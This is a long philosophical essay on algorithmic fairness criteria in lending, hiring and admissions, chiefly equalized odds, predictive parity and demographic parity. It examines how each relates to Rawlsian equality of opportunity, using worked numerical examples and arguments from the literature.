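### What the assumption requires in hiring and lending

In the salary example, the label is the salary that would improve an employee's performance, which can differ from the salary the employee merits. An experienced and dedicated employee might work just as well for less money, and so get a low label, but still merit high pay.

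For hiring, the label might be a supervisor's rating after the first year. An employer who equates this rating with effort-based utility has to believe that nothing outside the employees' responsibility affects it. Prejudiced supervisors would make this belief false, and so would unequal training or mentoring. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describe an investment bank that gives women smaller portfolios and fewer responsibilities than their male colleagues, and promotes them more slowly. When a senior post opens, the men have stronger records. If the bank bases the label on those records, it credits the men for opportunities that it gave only to them.

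Customers' prejudice can also distort a label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restaurant owner who wants to hire waiters that bring customers back. The owner has no racial prejudice, but most of the customers do, and they don't return if a member of a minority serves them. Suppose that 50 of 100 majority applicants would bring customers back, compared with 5 of 100 minority applicants. A perfect predictor selects those 55 applicants and nobody else, so it satisfies equalized odds, but who counts as "qualified" depends on the customers' racism.

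Philosophers call such traits reaction qualifications, because they depend on how other people react. Many are harmless, and a comedy club, for example, may fairly prefer comedians whom audiences find funny. Someone has to judge which reactions an employer may take into account, and the error rates do not help with that judgment.

In lending, repayment looks like a better measure of what people are accountable for, since borrowers promise to repay. But luck also affects who repays. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which affects people regardless of their choices. A borrower who puts the loan into a risky investment and loses it has bad option luck, while one who becomes too ill to work has bad brute luck. If both default, they get the same label. A third borrower who was about to default may be labeled as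 having repaid because rich parents made the payments.

Some of this luck has yet to occur when the lender decides. Two applicants may have the same income, savings and habits until one of them loses a job the following year. By the label, only one of them was qualified for the loan. Heidari and colleagues discuss a similar case, that of drunk driving. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they cause an accident, because luck largely decides which ones do. By the same reasoning, the two loan applicants were equally deserving when they applied, and the label separates them by something for which neither is accountable.

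Even real choices may reflect unequal circumstances. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a young woman from a poor family takes a low-paid job instead of going to university because her mother is gravely ill and needs expensive medicine. A richer friend goes to university and later earns far more. If a bank later finds that the friend is the safer borrower, the difference results from a choice, but the poorer woman should hardly have to bear the full consequences of it.

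A lender might answer that it wants to know who will repay, which is plainly relevant to lending, and isn't trying to measure what people deserve. This is reasonable, but it replaces the argument's claim about accountability with the weaker claim that the label captures relevant qualifications. Formal equality of opportunity is concerned with those qualifications, while Rawls's principle also covers how people came to have them.

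### Fair contests and fair life chances

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich centre their account on this distinction. In 2021 they still listed equalized odds and demographic parity among the criteria computer scientists had used to try to put Rawls's principle into practice, but they criticized the attempt. Rawls wanted children to have the chance to develop their talents, and by the time a program assesses a job application, it is too late for that. Researchers had therefore reinterpreted the principle as a way to judge applicants.

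A year later, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022) changed their classification of equalized odds. *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* separates two principles. A fair contest is open to everyone and judges people only on relevant qualifications. Fair life chances exist when morally arbitrary factors, such as race or parents' wealth, do not affect people's chances of success over a lifetime. A contest takes place at one decision point, whereas life chances also depend on earlier schooling and training and on later opportunities. The paper places equalized odds among the rules for fair contests and Rawls's principle among those for fair life chances.

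Arif Khan and her co-authors connect equalized odds with what the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin calls "formal-plus" equality of opportunity. Fishkin is concerned with tests whose errors are larger or more frequent for some groups. Khan and her co-authors use the example of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Students who can afford a lot of preparation get scores that overstate how well they will do at university, and students who cannot get scores that understate it. Fishkin would give the underrated students bonus points to correct the error. In a contest that is fair in this sense, errors do not depend on group membership, and equalized odds expresses much the same idea in terms of error rates.

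Fishkin's bonus points are meant to make predictions more accurate, but the lender that equalized its error rates by treating group A worse made its predictions less accurate. Formal-plus equality of opportunity therefore supports equalized odds when error rates differ because a test underrates one group, but supports it less clearly when they differ for other reasons.

In an example about college admissions, Arif Khan and colleagues show how much further Rawls's principle goes. Two groups with equal native talent have very different test scores because of their circumstances. A single cut-off excludes almost everyone in the lower-scoring group. A formal-plus approach sets a lower cut-off for that group, on the view that the test underrates its members. Suppose the college admits two equally talented students, Alice from the lower-scoring group and Bob from the other. Alice will probably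 have to work much harder than Bob to do well, because she arrives with less preparation. On their reading of Rawls, the college should also give her tutoring and a scholarship, so that she and Bob have equal prospects in the next contest. An audit for equalized odds covers only whom the college admitted, so the result is the same whether or not Alice gets this help.

The name "Rawlsian" in the model of Heidari and colleagues is therefore misleading. In one of their illustrations, a man and a woman each have five years of education, which represents effort, and the policy must give them the same job prospects. This prevents a sexist employer from preferring the man. But Rawls's principle also concerns how people get their education. If class determines which equally talented children can stay in school, treating people with equal schooling equally leaves that inequality in place.

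Williams's warrior example illustrates the same point. Suppose 600 of 1,000 rich children and 30 of 1,000 poor children grow up strong enough to be warriors, and a perfect test of strength selects exactly those 630. The true positive rate is 100 per cent and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, so equalized odds holds. Fishkin's bonus points would change nothing, because the test makes no mistakes. If no poor children were strong enough, the criterion could not properly compare the groups, because the true positive rate for poor children would be zero divided by zero.

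### The graduate-school case

Castro and colleagues test equalized odds against formal equality of opportunity with a case about graduate school admissions. The school requires an exam that is held only on a minority group's religious holiday, so most members of the group cannot take it and cannot apply. A few take it anyway. The exam is perfectly accurate, so candidates pass if and only if they are qualified. Equalized odds therefore holds among the candidates, but the places are not open to everyone. The criterion fails to detect a violation of even the least demanding conception of equality of opportunity.

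The result depends on whom an auditor counts as an applicant. If the auditor included everybody who wanted to apply, qualified people who did not apply would count as rejected, and the minority's true positive rate would be very low. But an organisation's records usually cover only people who completed an application.

In another version, everyone can sit the exam, but members of the minority do poorly because they cannot afford the preparation they need. Castro and colleagues use this version to show that formal equality of opportunity is not enough for fairness, but it is equally a problem for equalized odds. Suppose preparation makes people better at the subject, and the exam accurately shows who is ready for the course. The school then makes no mistakes about either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. The unfairness lies in how people acquired their qualifications before the exam,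 so it does not show up in the exam's error rates. Castro and colleagues conclude that equalized odds is liable to miss unfairness whenever group membership affects people's qualifications.

They also argue that an employer can satisfy formal equality of opportunity without satisfying equalized odds. In their example, an employer's minority applicants are better qualified because other firms turned them away. All applicants take the same free, highly accurate test, and the employer judges them all on merit. But the test may still recognise qualified minority applicants more often than equally qualified majority applicants, because the groups' base rates differ. If they are right, equalized odds is neither sufficient nor necessary for formal equality of opportunity, although the two often have similar implications.

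### What a selector answers for

A defender of equalized odds can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a bank, unlike a school system, cannot change how its applicants grow up. Arif Khan and colleagues support part of this reply in their 2021 paper. They observe that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in different circumstances. Similarly, a bank that lent to people who would have repaid only if they had been luckier would soon be in financial trouble.

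On this view, a selector is responsible for its own selection and society is responsible for the rest. Equalized odds fits this division well because it compares error rates, which describe what the bank does with reliable and unreliable borrowers, rather than base rates, which describe the borrowers before the bank dealt with them. Heidari and colleagues make the same division in their model, where a perfect predictor gives nobody an advantage, however unequal the groups may be.

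Navin (2017) notes in *Equality of opportunity* that philosophers disagree about whether this ideal should regulate individual choices or only institutions. If it regulates only institutions, the reply protects the bank from a complaint based on Rawls. But the bank also cannot cite Rawls in support of equalized odds, because his principle would not apply to a single lender's error rates.

The reply is also weaker when the selection itself helps people become qualified. A new employee gets training and experience that help with the next application, while the rejected applicant falls further behind. A bank that charges a risky borrower a very high interest rate makes default more likely, and a default damages the borrower's credit record. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the term "discrimination laundering" for cases in which one employer illegally denies women training on the job and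 another may later legally reject them for their lack of skills. A university's claim to be responsible only for the selection is especially weak, since university places are among the main ways people develop their abilities.

A selector may also be responsible for reinforcing earlier injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair when its predictions are worse for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve them without unreasonably reducing its accuracy for others. If earlier injustice caused the inaccuracy, a person who uses the model anyway reinforces that injustice. Deborah Hellman argues more broadly that a decision can wrong someone by compounding an injustice she has already suffered. A speaker at the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020) doubted this, but argued that decision procedures can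 contribute to future injustice by keeping unequal patterns of status and opportunity in place. On any of these views, a bank is not excused simply because it did not create the inequality.

Even someone who accepts the reply has to count more than error rates as part of "the selection". The graduate school chose a test that takes place on a religious holiday, and the restaurant owner chose to count customers' prejudice as a qualification. Selectors also decide how demanding the requirements are. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich describe a company that needs software engineers and is willing to train them. It ignores degrees, gives every applicant a short programming task, and chooses interviewees by lottery from those who complete it. If completing the task is the label, qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in every group, as equalized odds requires. A company that demanded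 a degree could also satisfy equalized odds, but its label would count capable people who could not afford university as unqualified.

Equalized odds can therefore express formal equality of opportunity when tests are imperfect. If the label is a relevant and reliable measure of qualification, qualified applicants face the same risk of mistaken rejection, on average, in every group, and unqualified applicants have the same chance of mistaken acceptance. This protects people from a selector that judges some groups more accurately than others, but only after they have managed to apply and only for the qualifications they already have. To express Rawls's principle, the label would have to record native talent and willingness to use it. Banks and employers do not observe either of these directly, and a bank that selected borrowers by such a label would lend to people who might have been able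 to repay if they had grown up in a different family.

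## What group error rates guarantee to an individual applicant

Equalized odds gives qualified applicants in each group the same risk of mistaken rejection only on average. A loan applicant may care more about whether her own chance was fair, which the group rate doesn't show. Suppose a fifth of the qualified applicants in each group are self-employed, and the lender's program rejects everyone who is self-employed but selects all the other qualified applicants. The true positive rate is 80 per cent in both groups, but the self-employed applicants had no chance of getting a loan and the other qualified applicants were certain to get one.

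Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object to how the philosopher Sune Holm based several group criteria on John Broome's principle of fairness. They argue that the principle requires actual individuals to have equal chances of a good, such as an accurate prediction, and that the group criteria do not ensure this.

A defender of equalized odds could require only that an applicant's group not lower her chances, but a predictor can meet this weaker standard and still have unequal error rates.

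### Hedden's rooms and coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden describes such a predictor in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Everyone in a population gets a weighted coin at random and then goes at random into room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor predicts heads if that number is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. In the table, each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as its number implies.

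| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a chance of 0.75, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with a chance of 0.6, 10 with 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

In Hedden's coin example, the predictor violates equalized odds and demographic parity even though the two rooms have equal base rates. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there happen to have biases close to 0.5, while those in room A have biases far from it. Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, he rules out all but calibration within groups as necessary conditions for fairness. This criterion requires that in every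 group, the share of people with a given risk score who turn out positive equals that score.

Hedden concedes that the example is unrealistic. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk. He needs only one fair predictor with unequal error rates to make his point, and he accepts that unequal rates can still be evidence of unfairness. His argument is mainly about predictions. A bank could still use a fair predictor to make unfair decisions, and he mentions different cut-offs for different groups as one possible remedy.

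Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hertweck (2023) summarizes this position in *People are not coins*. One difference is that each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, whereas a lender has to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying from the records of other people. The lender also decides which facts to use, and an applicant can object to that decision. Hedden deliberately chose an example that avoids this dispute, since everyone agrees that the number on the coin is the right fact to use.

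### One cut-off, different error rates

The same effect occurs in lending when groups differ in risk. Suppose the lender's score divides applicants into a strong band, in which 90 per cent repay, and a weak band, in which 15 per cent repay. These percentages are the same in both groups. Group A has 600 strong and 400 weak applicants, and group B has 200 strong and 800 weak, so the base rates are again 60 and 30 per cent. The lender approves everyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying, so it approves the whole strong band.

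| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 200 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 540 | 180 |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 60 | 120 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3% |

The lender treats everyone with the same score alike, yet it turns away 40 per cent of the reliable borrowers in group B and only 10 per cent of those in group A. Group B has many more people in the weak band. Only a small share of them would repay, but those who would make up a large part of the group's reliable borrowers. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates depend on people far from the cut-off as well as on those at the margin. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) argues that criteria of this kind have deep statistical limitations, though it grants that blaming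 unequal error rates on a faulty algorithm or faulty data is understandable.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2023) sets out the philosopher Robert Long's argument that unequal error rates between groups give an individual applicant no complaint about the procedure. A rejected borrower from group B might object that she faced a 40 per cent risk of mistaken rejection because of her group. Long argues that if she had belonged to group A and everything else about her had been the same, she would have had the same score and still been rejected, so the inequality gives her no reason to wish she belonged to the other group.

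### Qualification as an objective chance

Defenders of equalized odds can answer by counting a person as qualified if her true chance of heads is above 0.5, rather than by how her coin lands, as Hedden does. His predictor then classifies everyone correctly, so its true and false positive rates are the same in both rooms and the case is no longer a counterexample. Under this definition, equalized odds requires the procedure to give qualified people the same objective chance of correct classification in every group, and to do the same for unqualified people.

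This version also covers the case of the two loan applicants who were alike until one lost a job. If they had the same true chance of repaying when they applied, either both were qualified or neither was, and the later job loss does not change that.

A lender sees only evidence of applicants' chances of repaying, not the chances themselves. In the lending example, the score of 15 per cent could have two meanings, and the repayment records would be identical under both. Each of the 800 weak applicants in group B may really have a 15 per cent chance of repaying. Then none of them is qualified in the new sense, the lender has made no mistakes, and equalized odds holds. Or 120 of them may be practically certain to repay and 680 practically certain to default, all with the same score. If the other bands are mixed in the same way, the lender rejects 40 per cent of qualified people in group B and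 10 per cent in group A, and equalized odds fails.

The second possibility is a particular danger for disadvantaged groups, because disadvantage makes qualified people look unqualified. An able applicant may have gone to an unprestigious university because she could not afford another, and a careful borrower may have little wealth. Questionnaires that predict reoffending count a lack of job opportunities as a sign of risk, even for people who would never reoffend. Long's comparison does not help such a person much. She would also have been rejected with the same record in the other group, but equally reliable people in that group are less likely to have such a record.

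The revised criterion explains what a qualified person could complain about, but it is much harder to use as a test. A lender that makes the best use of all its evidence may still be unfair and have no way to find out. An auditor cannot check the criterion by counting repayments either, because that measures the original form of equalized odds.

### Matched applicants and equal care

Another response keeps the recorded outcomes but changes which people are compared. Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, uses matching, a method from causal research that pairs members of one group with similar members of the other.

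Suppose an auditor matches the lender's applicants by score, pairing the 200 strong applicants in group B with 200 of the strong applicants in group A, and the 400 weak applicants in group A with 400 of the weak ones in group B. In each matched group of 600, 240 people repay and the lender approves 180 of them, so the true positive rate is 75 per cent in both. The two groups also have equal false positive rates and equal shares of approved applicants who repay. Beigang argues that matching in this way removes the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity.

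Matching is a closer test of whether an applicant's group affected her outcome, but the auditor must decide which characteristics make two applicants similar. If the auditor uses the lender's own score, any lender with one cut-off and a calibrated score will pass, even if the score relies on neighbourhood and fails to identify steady payers in poor areas. Matching also requires similar people in both groups. In Hedden's example, no one in room A has a coin similar to any in room B.

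According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. A lender that mistakenly rejects many applicants from one group but mistakenly approves few may be less worried about wronging that group's members than members of other groups.

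The one-cut-off lender looks bad on this test. It makes 60 mistaken approvals and 60 mistaken rejections in group A, but 20 and 120 in group B. Yet it applies the same standard to everyone, so the difference comes from how risk is distributed within each group, not from a lack of care. Equalized odds would not necessarily make the ratio the same in both groups. The earlier lender, with true and false positive rates of 80 and 20 per cent, makes two mistaken approvals for every three mistaken rejections in group A, and seven for every three in group B. Because Babic and Johnson King claim only prima facie evidence, these cases do not refute them, but an auditor would need to know the base rates and cut-offs before accusing anybody of indifference.

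### Equal predictive value

Some philosophers think error rates are the wrong thing to equalize. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that the only formal criterion of procedural fairness is equal predictive value, which means that a given prediction must be correct equally often in every group. In 2023 he defended a measure based on error rates, which he now considers a mistake.

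His argument starts from what the decision-maker knows. A false positive rate describes people whose true status is already known, and nobody needs a prediction about them. A bank knows only that its program has predicted that an applicant will default, so it should ask how often such predictions are wrong, because an estimate that ignores the prediction leaves out available evidence.

Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows he is not carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his risk of a false alarm from the error rate for harmless people, but security staff cannot, because they do not know he is harmless. Hinsch denies that they must always act on what the passenger knows about himself. In lending, he adds, the applicant is often as uncertain as the bank about whether she will repay, and the bank may have better information.

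He also argues that unequal error rates are ambiguous because they may come from a biased predictor or merely from different base rates, and one has to look at predictive values to find out which. He thinks unequal error rates can still matter because they affect, for example, how many women become executives, but he considers this a question of distributive justice, not of fair procedure.

Equal predictive value usually conflicts with equalized odds. If b is a group's base rate, T its true positive rate and F its false positive rate, then among the people the lender selects:

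odds of being qualified = b / (1 − b) × T / F

Equalized odds gives both groups the same true positive rate (T) and false positive rate (F), so a difference in base rates carries over to the people approved. If T is 80 per cent and F is 20 per cent, 86 per cent of approvals are correct in group A (480 of 560), but only 63 per cent in group B (240 of 380). These percentages can match only if F is zero. By the same reasoning, rejections can be equally reliable only if T is 100 per cent. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, by Erman, Furendal and Möller, names imperfect prediction and unequal base rates as two conditions that together rule out satisfying both equalized odds and equal reliability.

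Base rate tracking is a weaker criterion, which requires only that differences between groups' average scores match the differences between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that even this criterion is compatible with equalized odds only in trivial cases. The result is close to McNamara's theorem about selection rates.

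The two standards can also differ on who has a complaint. The lender with equal error rates rejects 440 people from group A, 120 of whom (27 per cent) would have repaid, and 620 from group B, 60 of whom (10 per cent) would have repaid. Hinsch measures unfair disadvantage by how often an unfavourable prediction is wrong, so on his view this lender treats group A unfairly.

Lippert-Rasmussen finds this implausible in ordinary hiring. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past discrimination kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90 per cent of the time, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84 per cent) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27 per cent) are qualified. Yet researchers who sent the committee identical applications under male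 and female names would find no bias, and most people would accept that result.

The lower predictive value for women doesn't give a man an obvious complaint either. An unqualified man had a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly approved, and would have had the same chance if he had been a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen thus applies Long's argument to predictive value as well. He concludes that neither criterion is necessary for fairness, because fairness concerns each individual's chances and both criteria concern probabilities in groups.

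His example does assume the answer for error rates, because it gives every qualified applicant the same 90 per cent chance. In the lender's case with one cut-off, the predictive values are equal, but reliable borrowers in the weak band have no chance of a loan, so equal predictive value guarantees them nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu raises a related problem. A score can mean the same for men and women, or for black and white people, but unless it is perfect it cannot mean the same for every group a person belongs to.

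*Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2019) proposes that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. This principle covers both criteria. A summary of the theory, *Fair Equality of Chances*, derives equalized odds by treating the label as the justification and the decision as the benefit. Swapping these roles gives equal predictive value. The first reading is more natural for a loan applicant, because the loan is what she stands to gain. But it still depends on the Rawlsian model's assumption that the label justifies giving her the loan.

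### Cut-offs, lotteries and levelling down

A lender that wants equal error rates usually has to treat the same score differently in different groups. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) examines the method Hardt and colleagues proposed, which equalizes error rates by adjusting a model's scores without retraining it.

The adjustment begins with separate cut-offs. For a calibrated score, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is:

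cut-off = cost of a mistaken approval / (cost of a mistaken approval + cost of a mistaken rejection)

If a mistaken approval and a mistaken rejection cost a lender the same, the cut-off for approval is a 50 per cent chance of repayment. For the lender in the credit study, a mistaken approval cost about four and a half times as much as a mistaken rejection, so the cut-off was 82 per cent. Using different cut-offs for two groups therefore implies that the same mistake matters more in one group than in the other. Weerts and colleagues think past injustice could sometimes justify this, but it needs an argument, and simply maximizing accuracy under equalized odds does not provide one.

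Separate cut-offs may still fail to equalize both error rates, because moving a group's cut-off changes both. The method then sets two cut-offs for a group, approves everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for applicants in between.

If the lender with strong and weak bands loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, its most profitable way to satisfy equalized odds is to reject 179 of the 600 strong applicants in group A at random and to approve 63 of the 800 weak applicants in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 63 per cent and a false positive rate of 11 per cent. Group A loses 161 loans that its members would have repaid, while group B gains 9 such loans and 54 that end in default.

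Weerts and colleagues object that such adjustments level down, meaning that they achieve equality by making some people worse off without making anyone better off. Cut-offs and lotteries add no information about applicants, so if a predictor is less accurate for one group, they can equalize the error rates only by making its predictions worse for the other. The 54 extra borrowers who default may be worse off than if the lender had turned them down.

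They allow an exception when places are scarce. If an employer can interview only a fixed number of people, each mistaken rejection in one group frees a place for someone in the other, and that person may gain a lot. In medicine there is often no such benefit, because misdiagnosing more patients in one group does not help patients in another group whose disease is hard to detect.

The lottery can also give two applicants with identical records different answers, and it is hard to hold anyone to account for a random decision. Hardt and colleagues limit the lottery to scores between the two cut-offs. Weerts and colleagues point out that nothing limits how wide that range is, and that a score may misstate how uncertain a case is, so the lottery may not be confined to borderline cases. In the example above, the applicants in group A who lost the lottery each had a 90 per cent chance of repaying.

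### Demographic parity and the individual

Demographic parity guarantees a qualified applicant even less. In the kind of case that worried Hardt and colleagues, a lender selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from each group, but those selected are all qualified in group A and all unqualified in group B. The selection rate is 30 per cent in both groups, yet a qualified person in group B has no chance of a loan, a disparity that equalized odds would rule out.

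Parity can also fail people when being selected benefits only some of them. Weerts and colleagues imagine a deadly disease with a preventive treatment that has severe side effects. In one group the disease often causes no symptoms, so doctors miss more cases. To equalize treatment rates, doctors would have to treat more people from that group without evidence about which of them are ill. The number of people treated might match the true number of cases even though the treatment went to the wrong people.

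A procedure that satisfies both criteria can still treat individuals badly. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe a bank clerk who tosses a coin for every loan. Each applicant has a 50 per cent chance whatever their group, so selection rates and error rates are equal in expectation. But the decision has nothing to do with the applicant's ability to repay, so a reliable borrower who loses the toss has good reason to object.

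Hertweck and colleagues use the case to separate the question of how individuals should fare from the question of whether some groups fare worse than they should more often than others. Theories of distributive justice usually address the first question, for example by holding that equally deserving people should get the same. Real decisions always depart from that ideal to some extent, and group criteria test whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. In another example, every student in a class deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to each member of a small group. Grades vary so little across the class that the grading looks almost fair overall, but comparing the groups' averages exposes the bias.

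Group averages can therefore bear on claims about individuals. Hinsch finds it puzzling that a group could suffer unfairness if none of its members has. Hertweck and colleagues treat a gap between groups as a sign that a procedure may have treated individuals wrongly. That sign can mislead, as in the coin example, and equal rates can hide many problems, including a rule that rejects all self-employed people.

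Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose "leveling up", which replaces equality with a minimum for every group. For example, a lender might have to approve at least 60 per cent of qualified applicants in each group. The lender with one cut-off already meets this minimum and would not have to turn away anyone in group A. If the minimum were 70 per cent, then unless the lender found better evidence about its applicants, it would have to approve 200 more people from the weak band in group B, and 170 of them would default.

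## When differences in qualification are themselves unjust

Equalized odds and a minimum true positive rate both take the label as given. If 600 applicants in group A are labeled qualified and only 300 in group B, both rules apply in the same way whatever caused the difference. The records may understate what group B can do, or injustice may have kept its members from developing the same abilities as group A.

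### Four stages

People are born with some potential, which develops into ability. Records give partial evidence of that ability, and a selector uses them to make a decision. Differences between groups can arise at each step. Suppose two groups have the same potential to become good salespeople, but one is poorer. Its members more often take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships, so fewer of them learn to sell well. Their CVs may also understate the skill they have, and an employer may prefer a candidate from the richer group even when a candidate from the poorer group has an equally good CV.

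Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, modelled the last three stages. They distinguish the qualities a selector would like to judge from the evidence it actually has. A college may want students with grit, for example, but all it sees is their answers to a questionnaire about grit. Since nobody observes the quality itself, any claim that a decision is fair relies on an assumption about how the quality relates to the evidence. Friedler and his co-authors name two such assumptions:

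- "What you see is what you get" means that the evidence reflects people's real qualities, apart from small errors.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same real qualities, whatever the evidence suggests.

If the records are accurate, a selector that treats people with similar records alike also treats people with similar qualities alike, and forcing equal selection rates would be unfair to some better-qualified people. If the groups are really equal, the gap in their records is an error, and equal selection rates correct it. The mathematics cannot show which assumption is true. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American students. This is a reason to doubt the records, but it does not prove that the groups are equal, because a test can exaggerate a real difference, in which case both assumptions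 are false.

"We're all equal" also has a looser reading, in which the groups may differ in ability today, but a selector should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things like the quality of neighbourhood schools. Friedler and colleagues combine the two readings because they lead to the same mathematics. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, separate them. On the first reading, the records are wrong. On the second, the records may be accurate, but society has treated the people they describe unjustly.

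Hertweck and colleagues distinguish measurement bias from "life's bias" by adding potential as a stage before ability. Measurement bias arises between ability and records, while life's bias arises between potential and ability and covers everything that leads people with equal potential to develop differently. Only the unjust part of life's bias is developmental injustice. On some views, for instance, parents treat nobody unjustly by reading their children bedtime stories, even if the habit raises test scores and is more common in some cultures. Free choices can also produce differences between individuals. But if two groups start with equal potential and one makes worse choices on average, something beyond its members' control probably explains the pattern.

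### Lenient clerks and single parents

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) describes a bank whose records show that women have repaid their loans less often than men. This is partly because clerks were more lenient with men who missed a deadline, and partly because women are more often single parents, whose expenses are hard to predict. Hertweck and colleagues classify the clerks' leniency as measurement bias and the effect of single parenthood as life's bias, which is unjust if it results from unjust social structures.

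Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and that the bank uses a program that predicts its own records perfectly.

| Stage | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay on time in equal circumstances | 450 | 450 |
| Actually pay on time | 450 | 300 |
| Have a record of paying on time | 600 | 300 |
| Get a loan | 600 | 300 |

The program satisfies equalized odds when the records serve as the label, but not when actual payments do, because it approves 150 of the 550 men who pay late and none of the 700 women who do. If the bank applied one deadline to everybody, the gap in approval rates would fall from 30 percentage points to 15, and the bank would stop mistaking late payers for punctual ones. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, point out that in a case like this, women repay more often than men with the same credit history.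 Here all 300 women with a good record pay on time, compared with 450 of the 600 men with a good record. Approving men and women with the same history at the same rate would therefore put women at a disadvantage.

Better records cannot close the other 15 points of the gap. A larger share of women really do pay late, and a program that predicted every late payment correctly would satisfy equalized odds. To approve equal shares of men and women, the bank would have to accept some women who will pay late or reject some men who will pay on time, and it would need a reason other than accuracy.

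Binns argues that the bank's main choice is whether to treat the difference as unjust. If it does, it can equalize approval rates or adjust each woman's record before comparing her with a man. Similarly, if a college concluded that adversity had lowered a group's test scores by an average of 100 points, it could add 100 points to the score of each applicant from that group. A man who complains under either method that a less qualified woman took his place is really disputing the assumption that her record understates her claim to it. Adjusting records requires an estimate of how much injustice damaged them, whereas demographic parity in effect assumes that injustice explains the whole gap.

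### A rule for demographic parity

Hertweck and colleagues reconstruct from this debate the rule that demographic parity is called for if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is measurement bias or developmental injustice. They reach it by extending Friedler's reasoning about faulty records to unjust differences in ability. A woman is not responsible for the clerks' strictness or for unjust circumstances that make it hard to pay on time. If it is unfair to deny her a loan because of the first, it seems unfair to deny her one because of the second. This argument contradicts the assumption behind equalized odds that the label reflects only what people are accountable for.

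Someone who cares about merit rather than responsibility might accept the rule only for measurement bias. If two employees contribute equally and biased records credit only one of them, the other has not received what she deserves. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that this reason does not extend to differences in what people actually contribute.

The rule also ignores how much of a gap comes from measurement bias. Suppose the clerks' leniency accounts for 15 of the 30 points in the lending case, and the rest comes from a difference in ability that nobody considers unjust. Measurement bias is still present and potential is still equal, so the rule requires demographic parity, which would remove the acceptable difference along with the error.

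Hertweck and colleagues themselves reject the rule, using one counterexample against each half of "if and only if".

### The prenatal therapy

The first case concerns a painful congenital disorder that greatly shortens life. Everyone has the same inborn risk, but a child's risk rises if the mother breathes in certain pollutants during pregnancy. Discrimination has kept many mothers in the green group in poverty, so mothers in that group are more likely than mothers in the orange group to live near chemical factories, and their children develop the disorder more often. The groups have equal potential and the developmental injustice is clear, so the rule calls for demographic parity.

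An expensive therapy can prevent a disorder in a child, but only if the mother receives it before the child shows symptoms. The therapy leaves the child with about one migraine a month, which is much better than the disorder but worse than being healthy. A perfectly accurate test identifies which fetuses need it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 green children and 10 of 1,000 orange children need the therapy. Doctors who follow the test treat twice as many green children as orange children, which violates demographic parity. To satisfy it, they would have to let ten green children develop the disorder, treat ten orange children who would have been healthy and so give them migraines, or do some of each.

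According to Hertweck and colleagues, nobody has a claim against the accurate test, because every child who needs the therapy gets it and every other child avoids the side effects. Any change would make at least one person worse off and benefit nobody. This argument does not require sacrificing some people for a larger total benefit, so it should persuade both utilitarians and people who reject utilitarianism.

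An obvious objection is that the therapy would harm most of the people in the example, so it does not benefit everyone. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the same is true of many goods in the fairness literature. A student may suffer at a university that is too demanding, and a prisoner released on parole may reoffend and return with a worse record. The reply is fair for loans too, because a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal.

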